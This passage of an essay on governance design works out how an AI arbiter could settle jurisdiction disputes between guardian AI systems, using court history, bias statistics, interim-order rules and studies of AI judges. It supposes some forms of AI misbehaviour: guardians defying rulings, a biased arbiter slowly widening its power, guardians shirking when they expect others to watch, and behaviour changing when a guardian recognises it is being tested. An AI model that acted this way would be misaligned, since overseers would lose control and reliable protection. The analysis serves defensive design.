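The standard deviation measures how far chance alone typically moves the result. With *p* = 0.52, the shift caused by the bias grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of *n*. The bias is therefore hard to distinguish from chance at first, but the shift exceeds the standard deviation after about 625 rulings.

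| Rulings | Average shift | Standard deviation | Chance that a fair arbiter would give the favoured guardian at least 52 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 steps | 10 steps | 38 per cent |
| 1,000 | 40 steps | 32 steps | 11 per cent |
| 10,000 | 400 steps | 100 steps | 0.003 per cent |

An auditor who saw 52 wins in the first 100 rulings would have no reason to suspect bias. The auditor would need about 3,900 rulings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, while accepting a one-in-twenty risk of accusing a fair arbiter. By then the mandate would have grown by about 155 steps.

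France's Tribunal des conflits decided 25 cases in 2020. At that rate, it would need more than 150 years to produce 3,900 rulings. A human board settling 24 disputes a day would need a little over five months, and an AI arbiter settling one a minute would need less than three days. A program could count the wins as fast as the AI arbiter issued rulings, but people would still have to decide how to respond. If they took 30 days to agree on a replacement, the Tribunal would decide about two more cases in that time, while the AI arbiter would issue 43,200 more rulings and move the boundary another 1,700 steps.

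The calculation assumes that an unbiased arbiter would decide half the disputes each way. But a guardian should win more than half if it brings only strong cases, and fewer if it objects to everything. L'Écuyer's point about Canada applies here too, because nobody can tell from a count of wins whether the arbiter is biased or the winner was usually right. To find out, somebody has to read a sample of the rulings and compare them with the mandates.

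The steps are also likely to vary in size. An arbiter might move the boundary slightly by ruling that "measures to contain an outbreak" include a model designing treatments. If it ruled that they include any model whose output might one day be useful in an outbreak, it would give the pathogen guardian much of the training guardian's work at once.

### When governments lose

An arbiter's bias does much less harm if the guardians ignore the arbiter, but they would then ignore its good rulings too. Five famous disputes between courts and governments suggest what decides whether a loser obeys. These disputes became famous because they were crises, so they are poor evidence of how often governments defy courts.

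In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Truman reported to Congress that he ordered the mills returned immediately, and that a strike shut down most of the industry the same day. The strike lasted until late July. The Court had no means of forcing a wartime president to return the mills, and obeying it brought on the strike he had seized them to prevent. Korman, in a work also titled *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, adds that most of the judges were Truman's personal friends and former allies, which suggests that judges' loyalty to the people who appoint them has limits.

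Russia's Constitutional Court fared much worse in 1993. On 21 September President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree, which the constitution then in force did not allow. The Court met that night and found that the decree was unconstitutional and that there were grounds to remove him from office. Yeltsin ignored the ruling. He would have lost the presidency by obeying, whereas Truman had lost only some steel mills. Two weeks later the army shelled the parliament building, and Yeltsin then suspended the Court, which did not resume its work until 1995.

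A German court was more cautious in 1932, in *Prussia v. Reich*. That July the national government had used the president's emergency powers to depose the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state, and put Chancellor Franz von Papen in charge of it. Carl Schmitt helped defend this in court. In October the court held that the president could temporarily hand the running of Prussia to a commissioner, but could not take away certain rights of the deposed ministers, mainly the right to represent Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament. The national government could accept this ruling because it lost little, as Papen kept control of the police and the administration. Even so, another decree removed the ministers' remaining rights the following February.

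In 2016 Poland's government avoided obeying a ruling of the country's Constitutional Tribunal by not publishing it. A law passed the previous December required at least 13 of the Tribunal's 15 judges to sit in most important cases, and a two-thirds majority to strike down a law. In March the Tribunal, sitting with only 12 judges, held that this law was unconstitutional. The government said the judges had ignored the rules in force and so had produced an opinion, not a ruling. The Tribunal's rulings take legal effect when the government publishes them in the official journal, and it didn't publish this one until 2018, after other laws had replaced the one the Tribunal had struck down.

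### The empty seat in South Korea

In 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court had to rule on a vacancy in its own membership. Within a few weeks, it was obeyed in one case and ignored in another.

*Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea* (Won, 2025) describes a dispute over who would sit on the court. Three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats had been empty since October 2024. After President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly declared martial law that December, the court had to decide whether to remove him, which takes six votes. With only six justices sitting, a single vote against removal would have kept him in office. The National Assembly chose three more justices, but the acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint them until the parties agreed. The Assembly impeached Han, and the next acting president, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three but not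 Ma Eun-hyuk.

On 27 February 2025 the eight sitting justices ruled unanimously that Choi had violated the Assembly's authority to choose justices. International IDEA's *Constitutional Court rules acting president had duty to fill court vacancy* (2025) notes that the ruling set no deadline and that Choi said he would respect it. Choi never appointed Ma. Han, who returned to office in March, did so on 8 April, 40 days after the ruling.

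Four days before that appointment, the court had removed Yoon from office. This far more serious decision took effect at once, and the country elected a new president on 3 June. One likely reason for the difference is that removing Yoon required nothing from him. Once the court ruled, he was no longer president, and officials treated him accordingly. Ma's appointment required a signature from the person who had lost the case, just as the Polish ruling required the losing government to print it. Rulings are probably much harder to defy if they take effect without the loser's help.

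On 30 November 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Han to three years in prison for refusing to appoint the three justices, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's ex-PM Han Duck-soo gets 3 years' jail*. The judges found that he had wanted to stop trials arising from martial law, including his own. When the Constitutional Court restored him to office 20 months earlier, it had seen no evidence that he meant to disable it, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Impeachment of Prime Minister Han Duck-soo dismissed* (2025). The prison sentence may persuade the next acting president to appoint justices sooner, but it came too late to fill the seat while the Constitutional Court was deciding Yoon's case.

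Stopping a court from sitting can be easier than defying it. In December 2024, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that required ten justices to hear a case, when only eight were in office. A year later, five of the eight declared the law void. *Constitutional Court Issues First Ruling of 2026, Revealing Internal Divides* (Lien and Wong, 2026) reports that the revived court gave its first ruling of the year in January, but three justices refused to take part, which left the ruling's validity in doubt.

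The Polish, Korean and Taiwanese courts each set aside a rule about how many of their judges had to sit. The South Korean court suspended its requirement of seven justices in October 2024, before the martial law crisis. Each court had a strong case, because politicians could otherwise shut it down by leaving seats empty or raising the quorum. But each also decided how far its own powers went. Attempts to weaken an arbiter can therefore enlarge its powers, because it has to overrule the limits on itself to keep working. Designers of an arbiter for guardians could make this less likely by naming substitute members in advance and letting each member stay until a successor arrives.

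### Why governments comply

The political scientist Georg Vanberg offers an explanation in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005). Courts cannot enforce their own rulings, so governments obey mainly when voters support the court and would notice if a government evaded a ruling. In a simplified version of this argument, a government obeys if

*qC* > *G*

where *G* is what it would gain by disobeying, *q* is the chance that voters notice, and *C* is what their anger would cost it. If *G* is 10 and *C* is 100, the government obeys as long as the chance of being noticed is above 10 per cent. Judges can make the same estimate and avoid rulings that they expect a government to ignore. That would help to explain why the German court asked for so little in 1932, and perhaps why Marshall asked for nothing in 1803.

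Washington was watching the steel mills closely in 1952, so *q* was close to 1. For a ruling about an obscure laboratory, *q* might be near zero, and a guardian would then obey only if its designers had trained it to. A public log of every ruling, and of what each guardian did afterwards, would raise *q*. It would do less to lower *G*, which may be as high for a guardian that expects obedience to cause a catastrophe as it was for Yeltsin.

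Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that politicians may also want a strong court as insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants judicial review to restrain the winner, so Ginsburg expects constitutions written when politics are more uncertain to create more powerful courts. The paper tests this on Eastern Europe by comparing the design of each country's court with the strength of the largest party in its legislature.

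The same reasoning helps explain obedience, because a party that expects to need the court later has a reason not to undermine it now. Guardians that each win about half their disputes would have this reason to accept defeats, but one that always won would not need the insurance, and one that always lost would never benefit from it. Aroney and Kincaid note that the Basque Country boycotted Spain's Constitutional Court for many years. A biased arbiter could therefore lose the obedience of the guardians it treats badly, which would limit its power but bring back the disputes it was supposed to settle.

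Insurance is a weaker motive for guardians than for political parties, because a guardian that treats every case as if it were the last has no use for protection in later ones.

### The choice between a weak arbiter and a dangerous one

Suppose the arbiter gives the data-centre run to the pathogen guardian, but the training guardian thinks the ruling is a disastrous mistake and prepares to cut the power line. If the arbiter controls no equipment, it can only repeat its ruling. South Korea's court did this. The Asia Business Daily's *Woo Won-sik* describes a written reply in which the court confirmed that the duty to appoint Ma still stood. Han appointed him the day after the reply became public, but at the same time he named two justices of his own choice, and the court then suspended their appointments.

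To enforce its rulings, the arbiter could be allowed to switch off a guardian that disobeys, but it would then hold something close to Hobbes's army. Because any serious dispute with the arbiter could end in its own shutdown, the training guardian might give way even on matters the arbiter had never ruled on. Hart's distinction between final and unlimited authority would offer little protection, because only the guardians are strong enough to hold the arbiter to its limits, and the arbiter could disable them one at a time. Mistakenly shutting down a guardian over a dispute about one unlicensed model would also leave people unprotected against all the others.

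Even the narrower lock, which blocks only the disputed act, would let the arbiter choose how to describe that act. If the arbiter could describe cutting the line as "interference with outbreak response", one ruling would block many other acts too.

### Letting others enforce the rulings

The arbiter has less power if someone else enforces its rulings. The engineers who run the data centre's power line could refuse any command to cut it unless the arbiter has ruled in the training guardian's favour. They could not cut the line on their own initiative, and would have no control over other power lines or laboratories. To disable the training guardian everywhere, the arbiter would need the cooperation of thousands of operators, most of whom would have time to notice that something was wrong.

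Whoever enforces a ruling should not be a party likely to lose by it. Poland's government was a party to the dispute and was also responsible for printing the ruling. The same problem would arise if the training guardian's developer managed the locks. If three independent organisations held keys and any two could apply a ruling, a single organisation that sided with the loser could not block it. Two organisations acting together still could, so this arrangement would make obstruction harder but not impossible.

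The European Union's Court of Justice already depends on others to carry out its rulings. As Aroney and Kincaid explain, national courts send it questions about European law and then apply its answers to their cases. National courts can therefore refuse, and according to Bzdera, high courts in France and Germany ignored one of its major rulings, in 1978 and 1981. But this dependence has not stopped the court from gaining power, since Bzdera also counts it among the centralists. An arbiter that cannot enforce its own rulings can still gain power if many others routinely carry them out. Third-party enforcement therefore guards against sudden abuse, but a gradual gain in power needs other remedies.

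### Fixed terms and human reversal

Replacing the arbiter regularly would limit how far any one arbiter's bias could move the boundary. Suppose a new one takes over after every 1,000 rulings, and each has a bias of the same small size as before but is equally likely to favour either side. After 10,000 rulings the boundary would typically have moved about 160 steps in one direction or the other, compared with 400 steps under a single biased arbiter. This works only if the biases are unrelated. Ten AI arbiters that one company trained on the same data might all lean the same way, in which case the shift would again be about 400 steps. Terms would also have to be measured in rulings rather than time, because an arbiter that decided a case a minute would finish 1,000 in less than 17 hours.

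Human members' terms should not be renewable, because a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. *Visions of Judicial Review* used records from three European constitutional courts with different rules on appointment and retention, and found that career concerns influenced judges' decisions.

People could also overrule the arbiter by rewriting the mandates, and experience with federal constitutions suggests that how easily they can do this matters a great deal. The chapters on Canada and the United States in Aroney and Kincaid's book both argue that courts there have had so much influence partly because their constitutions are hard to amend. Germany amends its constitution often. Its amendments added to federal power until a 2006 reform reversed the trend, and the court has since become friendlier to the states. In Mexico, by contrast, amendments increased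 federal power and held back judges who might have favoured the states. Easy amendment gives people more control over where the boundary goes, but they may move it the same way a biased arbiter would.

Switzerland and Ethiopia both leave final decisions to people outside the courts. Swiss judges cannot strike down federal laws, but 50,000 citizens or eight cantons can force a referendum on one. Changing the constitution takes a majority of voters both nationally and in most cantons. In Ethiopia, a chamber whose members represent the country's ethnic groups decides constitutional disputes. Because one party coalition dominated the country, Aroney and Kincaid suspect that the chamber served whoever controlled the central government. Letting humans reverse an arbiter's rulings is an independent check only if those humans are independent, though even a slow referendum could correct a misreading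 of the AI systems' mandates for later cases.

Courts can check each other too. In June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court began examining whether the Constitutional Court had violated a petitioner's rights by delaying a case, the first time a court had publicly raised the issue, according to Jung (2026) in *Court to Review Whether Constitutional Court's Trial Delays Violate Fundamental Rights*. Here a lower court is reviewing the conduct of a court that can rule on the powers of the state, whereas Hobbes's regress assumes that a chain of arbiters cannot loop back on itself. It is unclear whether the Constitutional Court would accept an adverse finding.

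### Rulings that do not bind later cases

In the earlier calculation, the boundary moves because each ruling changes how the arbiter reads the mandates in the next case. Without precedent, the arbiter would decide every dispute from the original wording. If it favoured one guardian in 52 per cent of 10,000 disputes, that guardian would win about 200 more than under a fair arbiter. Some of those extra wins could be disastrous, but the guardian's mandate would not widen.

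Precedent is hard to prevent, however. Courts in the continental European legal tradition are generally not strictly bound by earlier decisions, but Aroney and Kincaid report that lower courts in some of these countries follow the highest court anyway to avoid being overturned. Mexico and Brazil developed special doctrines that make certain rulings binding, and both have courts that clearly favour the central government. Guardians would learn to predict an arbiter's rulings even if no rule made earlier rulings binding. The pathogen guardian might then stop contesting cases it expected to lose, which would move the boundary without a ruling.

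Guardians would also keep rearguing the same points, as under Lincoln's approach, and each argument would give the arbiter another chance to be wrong. A compromise would let rulings bind later cases until they had moved the boundary a set distance, then suspend that effect until people had reviewed them. If the limit were a net 50 steps in either direction, a fair arbiter would reach it by chance after 2,500 rulings on average. An arbiter with the 52 per cent bias would reach it after about 1,200, and 98 per cent of the time in the favoured guardian's direction. However quickly the arbiter ruled, the boundary could not move more than 50 steps without review. But if the reviewers approved every shift without reading the rulings, the boundary could move another 50 steps each time.

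## What should happen while a dispute is undecided

Every arbiter takes time to decide, and an interim rule sets who may act, or what must stop, in the meantime. If the arbiter needs a day and the harm will come within an hour, the interim rule will in effect decide the outcome.

The five ways of settling disputes differ in how much they need an interim rule. Hobbes's sovereign hardly needs one, because it can give an order at once. A priority module can also act at once, so it needs one only for the cases it refers to people. A boundary court or a human board needs one for every case. Guardians that bargain need one too, because it determines what each of them gets while the talks continue.

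### Freezing the court but not the act

French law pauses court proceedings while a dispute over jurisdiction is undecided. In October 2024 the French government barred Israeli companies from showing certain military equipment at a naval trade fair near Paris, because Israeli forces might use it in Gaza or Lebanon. Israel Shipyards and two business associations sued the organiser in the Paris commercial court, and the prefect objected that the court had no jurisdiction. On 30 October, five days before the fair opened, the court rejected the objection and ordered the organiser to suspend the ban. The prefect raised the conflict on 12 November, after the fair had ended.

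The following March, the Tribunal des conflits (2025) declared the court's order void because the court should have given the prefect 15 days to raise the conflict, even though the companies had asked for an urgent ruling. The Tribunal also held that neither court system could review the ban, as it had with the jamming of Radio-Andorre.

If the commercial court had waited 15 days, the ban would have stood throughout the fair. The rule required the court to pause but left the government's act in force. A similar rule for guardians might stop each of them from issuing new orders about the run until the arbiter ruled. The operators would keep the model running in the meantime, so a rule that looked neutral would put the pathogen guardian's position into effect.

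The power to freeze a case can also be abused. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the prefect alone judges whether to raise a conflict. The Revue générale du droit's *Chapitre deux* (2021) describes an older procedure, reformed in 1828, that let the administration claim cases, with an obvious risk that it would do so arbitrarily. Even after the reform, the Conseil d'État at first decided the conflicts, although it was itself part of the administrative side.

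According to the Ministère de la Justice, French law now bars a prefect from raising a conflict in a criminal prosecution, or once a ruling on jurisdiction is no longer open to ordinary appeal. Guardians would need similar exceptions, so that the training guardian could not suspend a quarantine merely by objecting to it.

### Orders that keep a later ruling useful

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, decides case by case whether to order "provisional measures" to protect either side's rights until judgment. Under its rules, a request for such measures takes priority over all other cases, and the judges must meet at once if they are not sitting. Until they meet, the Court's president may call on both sides to act in a way that ensures a later order can still take effect.

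For guardians, a duty officer could do the president's job. Within minutes, and without judging whose case it was, the officer could tell the operators to save a copy of the model and tell everyone to leave the power line alone.

Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five conditions that the International Court of Justice usually requires before it orders provisional measures. The Court must appear to have jurisdiction. The right that the state claims must be plausible, and the measure must be linked to that right. There must also be a risk of harm that a final judgment could not repair, and the risk must be real and imminent. An arbiter between guardian AI systems could apply much the same test.

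The Court may order something that neither side requested, direct an order at the state that made the request, and change its order if the situation changes. In 1996, in the boundary dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria, it told both states to do nothing that might prejudice the other's rights or make the dispute worse. By 16 votes to 1, it also told them to observe a ceasefire in the Bakassi Peninsula that their ministers had agreed the month before, as the United Nations' *Case Concerning the Land and Maritime Boundary* (1996) records. An order to refrain from acting suits a dispute over land better than one over an outbreak, which can spread before the judgment.

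States long disagreed about whether they had to obey these orders, and scholars disagreed even more. The Court settled the question in 2001 in *LaGrand*, a case about two German nationals whom American courts had sentenced to death. It held that its provisional measures are binding.

Saengkrai and Yüksel compared requests before and after that judgment, up to the end of 2024. States asked for more separate measures afterwards, while the Court granted fewer requests in full and more in part. It became markedly stricter in cases without active fighting or an imminent threat to life. Other changes since 2001 may explain part of this, but the pattern makes sense because a binding order is more useful to the side that gets it. In 2025 the Court's president warned states not to use the procedure to advance their main arguments, a tactic that guardians could learn quickly.

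An interim order has to bind even a party that may turn out to be right. If guardians had to obey interim orders only when they were wrong about the merits, each would disobey whenever it was sure it was right. The Court applied this principle in a later case. In 2017 it ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, a body that represents the Crimean Tatars. Russia kept its ban in place. In 2024 the Court found that Ukraine had not proved the ban discriminatory, but that Russia had still broken the interim order.

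### A duty to try everything else first

Section 41 of South Africa's constitution, reproduced in the Parliament of South Africa's *Chapter three of the Constitution of South Africa*, requires an organ of state to make every reasonable effort to settle a dispute with another, and to exhaust all other remedies before it goes to court. Under the *Intergovernmental Relations Framework Act, 2005*, it must also have declared a formal dispute and failed to settle it before it can sue. Nobody can later use as evidence what the parties said in settlement talks, which should make them more candid.

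This duty would filter out many disputes that guardians could resolve themselves, but it doesn't settle what happens during the talks. In 2001 the national gambling regulator asked the Constitutional Court of South Africa to halt the award of a contract for monitoring gambling machines in KwaZulu-Natal. The judges unanimously refused to hear the request directly because the parties had not met their duty to cooperate, so the regulator got no interim order from the court.

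The duty is more useful when it also restrains whoever is about to act. In 2020 Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, reduced the supply to two municipalities that had used more power than their contracts allowed and had not paid for it. GroundUp's *Eskom loses bid to reduce power to municipalities* reports that the cuts disrupted sewage systems, hospitals and old age homes. The Supreme Court of Appeal held in *Eskom Holdings Soc Ltd v Lekwa Ratepayers Association and Others* (2022) that Eskom should have tried to settle with the municipalities before it cut the power. By the same principle, the training guardian would have to talk to the grid guardian before it interfered with the line.

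Eskom then went to the Constitutional Court of South Africa and lost by five votes to four. In *Case CCT291/21* (2022), the majority kept in force an order restoring the earlier supply until a court had reviewed the cuts. Eskom's loss was mainly financial, while residents faced irreversible harm. Eskom also argued that the extra supply strained the national grid. The majority replied that Eskom could still make warranted cuts if it followed a fair procedure.

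Restoring what existed before the dispute, though a natural interim rule, rewards whoever moves first. The unlicensed model was already running when the training guardian objected, so its operators would gain from having started it without asking.

An appeal can undo an interim order unless the rules also cover appeals. In a 2002 judgment, the Constitutional Court of South Africa explained that an appeal normally suspends a court's order. A court can make an exception and put the order into effect at once where waiting would be unjust. That exception would be useless if the loser could suspend it by appealing again.

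### Whether to stop or continue

Suppose that letting the run continue until the arbiter rules carries a 2 per cent chance of causing 1,000,000 units of harm, and that a needless stop would cause 5,000. The expected harm from continuing is 2 per cent of 1,000,000, or 20,000. A stop would be needless 98 per cent of the time, so its expected harm is 98 per cent of 5,000, or 4,900, which makes stopping clearly better.

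If stopping also carries a 3 per cent chance of the same large loss, because the model may be close to finding a treatment that works, the expected loss from stopping rises by 30,000 to 34,900. The expected loss from continuing is still 20,000, so continuing is now better, although the model is as dangerous as before.

In general, let *p* be the chance of the large loss *L* if the run continues, *q* the chance of it if the run stops, and *c* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is better if

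*qL* + (1 − *p*)*c* < *pL*

If *p* is 2 per cent, stopping is better as long as *q* is below about 1.5 per cent. If stopping carries no risk of the large loss, it is better only when *p* is above about 0.5 per cent. A guardian that objected over a one-in-a-thousand chance of the large loss would cause a loss of about 5,000 to avoid an expected loss of 1,000. Guardians therefore need something like the International Court's requirement that a claim be plausible.

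The length of the delay matters as well. Suppose the arbiter takes 12 hours, and each hour of running carries a 0.2 per cent chance that the model escapes. Virologists still have six hours' worth of its earlier designs to test, so a pause does no harm at first. After that, each hour without new designs adds a 0.5 per cent chance of the large loss. Adding up these small chances, and ignoring the minor cost of a pause, gives:

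| What happens during the 12 hours | Chance of the large loss |
|---|---|
| The model runs throughout | 2.4 per cent |
| The model stays off throughout | 3.0 per cent |
| The model stops for six hours, then resumes | 1.2 per cent |

A pause that expires automatically works better here than either simple rule. It also puts pressure on the training guardian to produce its evidence within six hours, whereas an open-ended stop would let it win by stalling.

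Continuing under limits may be better than either stopping or continuing freely. If cutting the model off from the internet left a 0.5 per cent chance of the large loss from escape and a 0.5 per cent chance of the same loss from slower work on treatments, the expected loss would be 10,000, half that of an unrestricted run.

In a real dispute, nobody would know these percentages. The training guardian would probably report a high *p* and the pathogen guardian a high *q*, and the interim rule has to apply before any arbiter has checked either figure. So designers would have to set the rule in advance for each kind of act. "Stop if in doubt" is sound when stopping cannot cause a comparable loss, people can easily undo the stop, and the stop lapses unless somebody with good reason renews it.

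Pausing the laboratory's DNA order usually passes this test, because the laboratory can fill it tomorrow. Pausing the run passes only if the operators save a copy of the model, and only while the virologists have designs left to test. Cutting the power line fails, because restoring the power would not bring back a patient who had died. Stopping is itself dangerous for the line, as it is for a cooling valve with no safe position, so the better interim rule is to leave the power on. Every guardian and operator would also need the same list of rules, or they could repeat the mistake at Überlingen, where the two crews followed different rules.

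### Cases that nobody brings

An interim rule that starts when a guardian objects does not cover gaps, because in a gap no guardian objects. The International Court may consider provisional measures on its own initiative, but only in a case a state has already brought. French courts have had a better tool since 2015. Any of them can refer a serious doubt about jurisdiction to the Tribunal des conflits before any court has declined the case, and the parties cannot appeal the referral.

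Even then, the procedure may not cover a case. The Conseil d'État reports one in which a clerk at an ordinary court forwarded an appeal to an administrative tribunal because the court supposedly lacked jurisdiction. The tribunal's president thought the ordinary courts should hear it and referred the case to the Tribunal des conflits as a gap in jurisdiction. The procedure for gaps did not apply because no ordinary court had made a decision, and the clerk's letter did not count as one.

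Guardians could also leave a case unhandled without refusing it. The pathogen guardian, for example, might mark the DNA sequences as low priority and never return to them. Silence should therefore count as refusal after a fixed time.

An order can be held until a guardian accepts it, but this works only for acts that need somebody's approval. If the model starts designing a more contagious virus, nobody will pause the work until a guardian notices, and each guardian may assume that another is watching. One remedy is to require two guardians to watch for the same activity.

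### Landau, Sagan and the value of a second guardian

The American political scientist Martin Landau defended this kind of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), against government reformers who tended to treat overlapping agencies as waste. He argued that a system without duplication is only as reliable as its weakest part, and that each added backup cuts the chance of total failure by a large factor, provided the backups fail independently.

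Suppose two guardians each miss 10 per cent of threats. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same threat 10 per cent of 10 per cent of the time, or 1 per cent. Adding a second guardian no better than the first would then cut missed threats tenfold.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, warned against counting on such gains. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding them might reduce security. An addition can cause a common-mode error that brings down the whole system, for example if a new guard secretly works for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. People who feel safer may also take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

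Shirking can reverse Landau's result even if the guardians' mistakes remain independent. Suppose one careful guardian misses 10 per cent of threats. If two guardians rely on each other and so each miss 40 per cent, then 16 per cent of threats (40 per cent of 40 per cent) get past both. The pair does worse than one careful guardian once each misses more than about 32 per cent, because 32 per cent of 32 per cent is roughly 10 per cent.

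Shared blind spots also let more threats through, though the effect is smaller in this example. Suppose each guardian still misses 10 per cent of threats, but half of those misses are threats that neither can recognise, perhaps because one company trained both. Together they miss about 5.3 per cent, so the second guardian cuts missed threats roughly in half instead of by nine-tenths.

Adding guards can backfire, but the evidence doesn't show that a second guard is generally useless. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added other ways in which extra guards could backfire, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited some evidence, including interviews with guards, that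 such effects were occurring at some American plants. But he pointed out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

Shirking is easier to measure in AI guardians than in human ones, as long as the AI doesn't recognise the test. Testers could send each guardian the same invented threats, sometimes telling it that another guardian is also watching for them and sometimes that it is alone. If it misses 10 per cent when told it is alone and 40 per cent when told it isn't, it is shirking because it expects the other guardian to catch them. The designers could then hide each guardian's findings from the other until both had reported.

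Landau's argument also applies better to watching than to commanding, since two guardians that can both give the laboratory orders will create new clashes.

### A guardian for unclaimed cases

Someone has to act on a danger even when every guardian has seen it and none considers it its own, so a default guardian would have to take every unclaimed case. In the laboratory gap, it would hold the DNA order and have experts examine the sequences, giving the arbiter time to choose well between the guardians that had declined the case.

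The danger is that the default guardian's mandate will keep growing. New technologies would tend to reach it first, because no other mandate would cover them. The other guardians could also hand it their hardest cases by declining them. Suppose there are 100 kinds of case, and the default guardian starts with 10. If each year the others give up 5 per cent of the kinds they still hold, the default guardian will have more than half of all kinds after 12 years. By then it would be much like Goertzel's Nanny, even though nobody had decided to build one.

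The four dissenting judges in the Eskom case had a similar worry. They argued that supplying residents was the municipalities' duty, and that if other courts followed the majority, Eskom would have to do the work of failing municipalities across the country. The majority rejected the prediction that this would bring down the grid. But an emergency order can shift a burden from a body that failed to one that can still act, which leaves the first body with less reason to improve.

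Such growth isn't inevitable. Canada's founding statute gives the national parliament power over matters not assigned to the provinces, yet the Privy Council read that power narrowly for decades. Designers of guardians would do better not to depend on an arbiter's restraint. They could let the default guardian watch, warn and hold, but not close a laboratory or shut down a model for good. They could also require it to pass each case to another guardian or to the human board within, say, two days. A guardian that declined a case would have to give its reasons, and if the same kind of case came back several times, people would have to add it to an ordinary mandate.

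These limits would work for the DNA order, which is harmless while the laboratory holds it, but not for an unfamiliar organism already spreading in a river, which a hold cannot stop. If no guardian has claimed the organism, the default guardian could have the power to order another guardian with suitable equipment to begin containment at once, for a few hours, while the human board decides who should take over.

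## Whether an AI can be the arbiter

A default guardian's emergency powers might give a human board a few hours to decide one dispute, but a bad outbreak could produce hundreds of disputes. An AI arbiter that took a minute over each could keep up, since it could hear 1,440 a day compared with the board's 24. It could also read a virus's genome or the log of a training run directly, while board members would rely on the guardians' accounts. Engineers could test it on thousands of invented disputes before it ruled on a real one. They could also run the same dispute again with one detail changed, which is harder to do with a human judge, who would remember the first version.

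In most experiments on AI judges, a model decides who should win a case or which of several answers is best. These are decisions on the merits, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about an arbiter that decides which system should handle a case.

### AI judges compared with human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, but the sympathetic portrayal did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while the judges had shown the opposite. They tried several ways of prompting the model to judge more like a human, and none worked.

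Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that AI should support human judgment rather than replace judges. But indifference to sympathy is close to what a boundary arbiter needs, because an arbiter is supposed to follow the mandates even when one guardian has the more appealing cause.

A later experiment comes closer to a competence ruling, because human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a lawsuit. Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. This is encouraging for disputes where the mandates clearly show which system is responsible, but it is weaker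 evidence about the data-centre run, where both mandates fit and the arbiter has to choose.

Posner remained sceptical and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Older models did much worse on a harder legal test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave three of them the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expect more than 90, and less than 40 per cent of their legal reasoning was accurate. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what an arbiter could do now. The examiners also complained that the written answers looked legitimate until somebody read them carefully. That complaint still matters more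 than the scores, because people reviewing an arbiter's rulings in a hurry may not read them carefully.

### Changes that should not matter

A sound arbiter changes its ruling when, and only when, a relevant fact changes. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested whether 25 AI judges gave the same rulings when requests were reworded. Some models vary even when the request is identical, so the study compared each judge's consistency across different wordings with its consistency when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced consistency on all four kinds of task, and by enough to matter in practice on two of them.

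Mandates are written rules, like the safety policies that AI systems apply in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). In one case from the paper, an AI agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. A small Claude model judged this unsafe under a policy that used the words "must not" and safe under one that used "is prohibited from". A drafter could unknowingly move a guardian's boundary through such a change in wording. In another case, a different model changed its verdict when the policy became more lenient, as it should have.

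Guardians set up by several countries would probably have mandates in several languages. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models apply the same rules, in English and in Korean, to customer-support conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models from different companies agreed at 0.71 with the English rules and 0.55 with the Korean ones. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64. When a customer had described an exception only indirectly, between 43 and 92 per cent of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model.

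An arbiter must also judge the limits of its own competence, and some evidence suggests that models do this unreliably. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which conditions an automatic checker could verify and which needed judgment. Every model either showed a bias relative to other models or changed its answers on borderline conditions when only the phrasing or format changed. GPT-4o hardly changed its answers when the researchers paraphrased a condition, but changed them more than any other model when they put it into a different template. A human panel that can cancel rulings outside the arbiter's powers therefore seems more necessary for an AI arbiter than for a court.

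### The better advocate

Guardians would argue their cases, and some would argue better than others. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much skilled advocacy helps. They took 15 appeals on which human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges ruled on random pairings. Because sides were assigned at random, an advocate that consistently won more than half its cases owed the excess to its advocacy rather than the law.

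Depending on the judge, the better advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

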